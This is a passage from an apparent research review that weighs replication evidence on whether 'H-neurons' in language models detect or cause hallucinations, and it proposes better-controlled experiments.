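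Two details of the method could also explain the fall. First, Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero coefficient, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive coefficients. Some of the silenced neurons may therefore be more active on correct answers. Second, Cavus and colleagues scored a refusal as wrong. If silencing the neurons made the model more cautious, it would refuse some questions it had previously guessed correctly, and its accuracy would fall even if it gave fewer false answers. Separate counts of correct answers, false answers and refusals would show whether this happened.

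Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the H-neurons of three models by factors from 0 to 3, using 200 held-out questions in each domain, and found no effect. Silencing the neurons raised the within-domain error rate by 0.19 points (p = 0.316), and tripling them lowered it by 0.06. Random neurons had almost no effect either. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons are diagnostic markers and not causal levers, at least for factual accuracy. Their selection measure multiplies the activation by the length of the weight vector but, unlike the original CETT, does not divide by the layer's output. The null result therefore applies to a closely related list of neurons, which may differ from the one that Gao and colleagues' procedure would return.

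The evidence for suppression is more encouraging for invented citations. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* used stability selection to choose neurons for each part of a citation from 1,769,472 candidates. Silencing the chosen neurons improved accuracy on particular parts of the citation, while silencing equal numbers of random neurons tended to reduce it. This is consistent with the chosen neurons contributing to errors. However, the evidence covers only one kind of hallucination in one large model, and the neurons came from a different selection procedure.

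Even a large and specific effect may not be the intended one. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes an experiment in which ablating 200 sparse-autoencoder latents changed a model's refusals far more than ablating random latents did. The ablation was making the model invent answers. When a second model checked the replies, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct answers had fallen from 8% to zero. Without that check, the change in refusals could have suggested that the latents help the model judge when to refuse. The replies in the H-neuron experiments need the same check, since very different changes in what the model writes can produce the same change in accuracy or compliance.

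### A verdict on each claim

The detection claim holds for short factual questions. Small sets of neurons predicted wrong answers in all of these studies, including in tests on datasets the probe had not seen. Whether the probes detect hallucination itself is less certain, because they may partly detect that the question is obscure. To settle this, a researcher could compare right and wrong answers to the same questions, using only neuron activity recorded before the first answer token. The neurons should then predict wrong answers better than a classifier that uses only the probability the model gives to its answer. If they don't, they are a convenient measure of uncertainty rather than a sign of something specific to hallucination.

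The strength of the evidence for the causal claim depends on the behaviour. There is fairly good evidence that scaling H-neurons affects compliance with false context and false premises, but the random-neuron control comes from one unreviewed replication on one small model. There is little evidence that silencing them reduces false answers in general. To settle both questions, an experiment should first choose the penalty without looking at any intervention results. It should then silence and amplify only the neurons with positive coefficients, on new questions, and compare the effects with those of 99 random sets matched for layer and average CETT. It should count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. It should also test unrelated abilities, which Cavus and colleagues name as the most important omission in their own study.

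The evidence is against unique localisation. The list changes with the sample, the penalty and the dataset, and lists with no neuron in common can carry some of the same information. No one has yet tested whether the unselected neurons matter to the behaviour as much as the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues suggest doing this with control neurons that correlate strongly with the selected set. If silencing or amplifying these neurons changes compliance as much as doing the same to the H-neurons, the behaviour does not depend uniquely on the list. If only the H-neurons have an effect, the claim of unique localisation would be worth re-examining, starting with the removal check.
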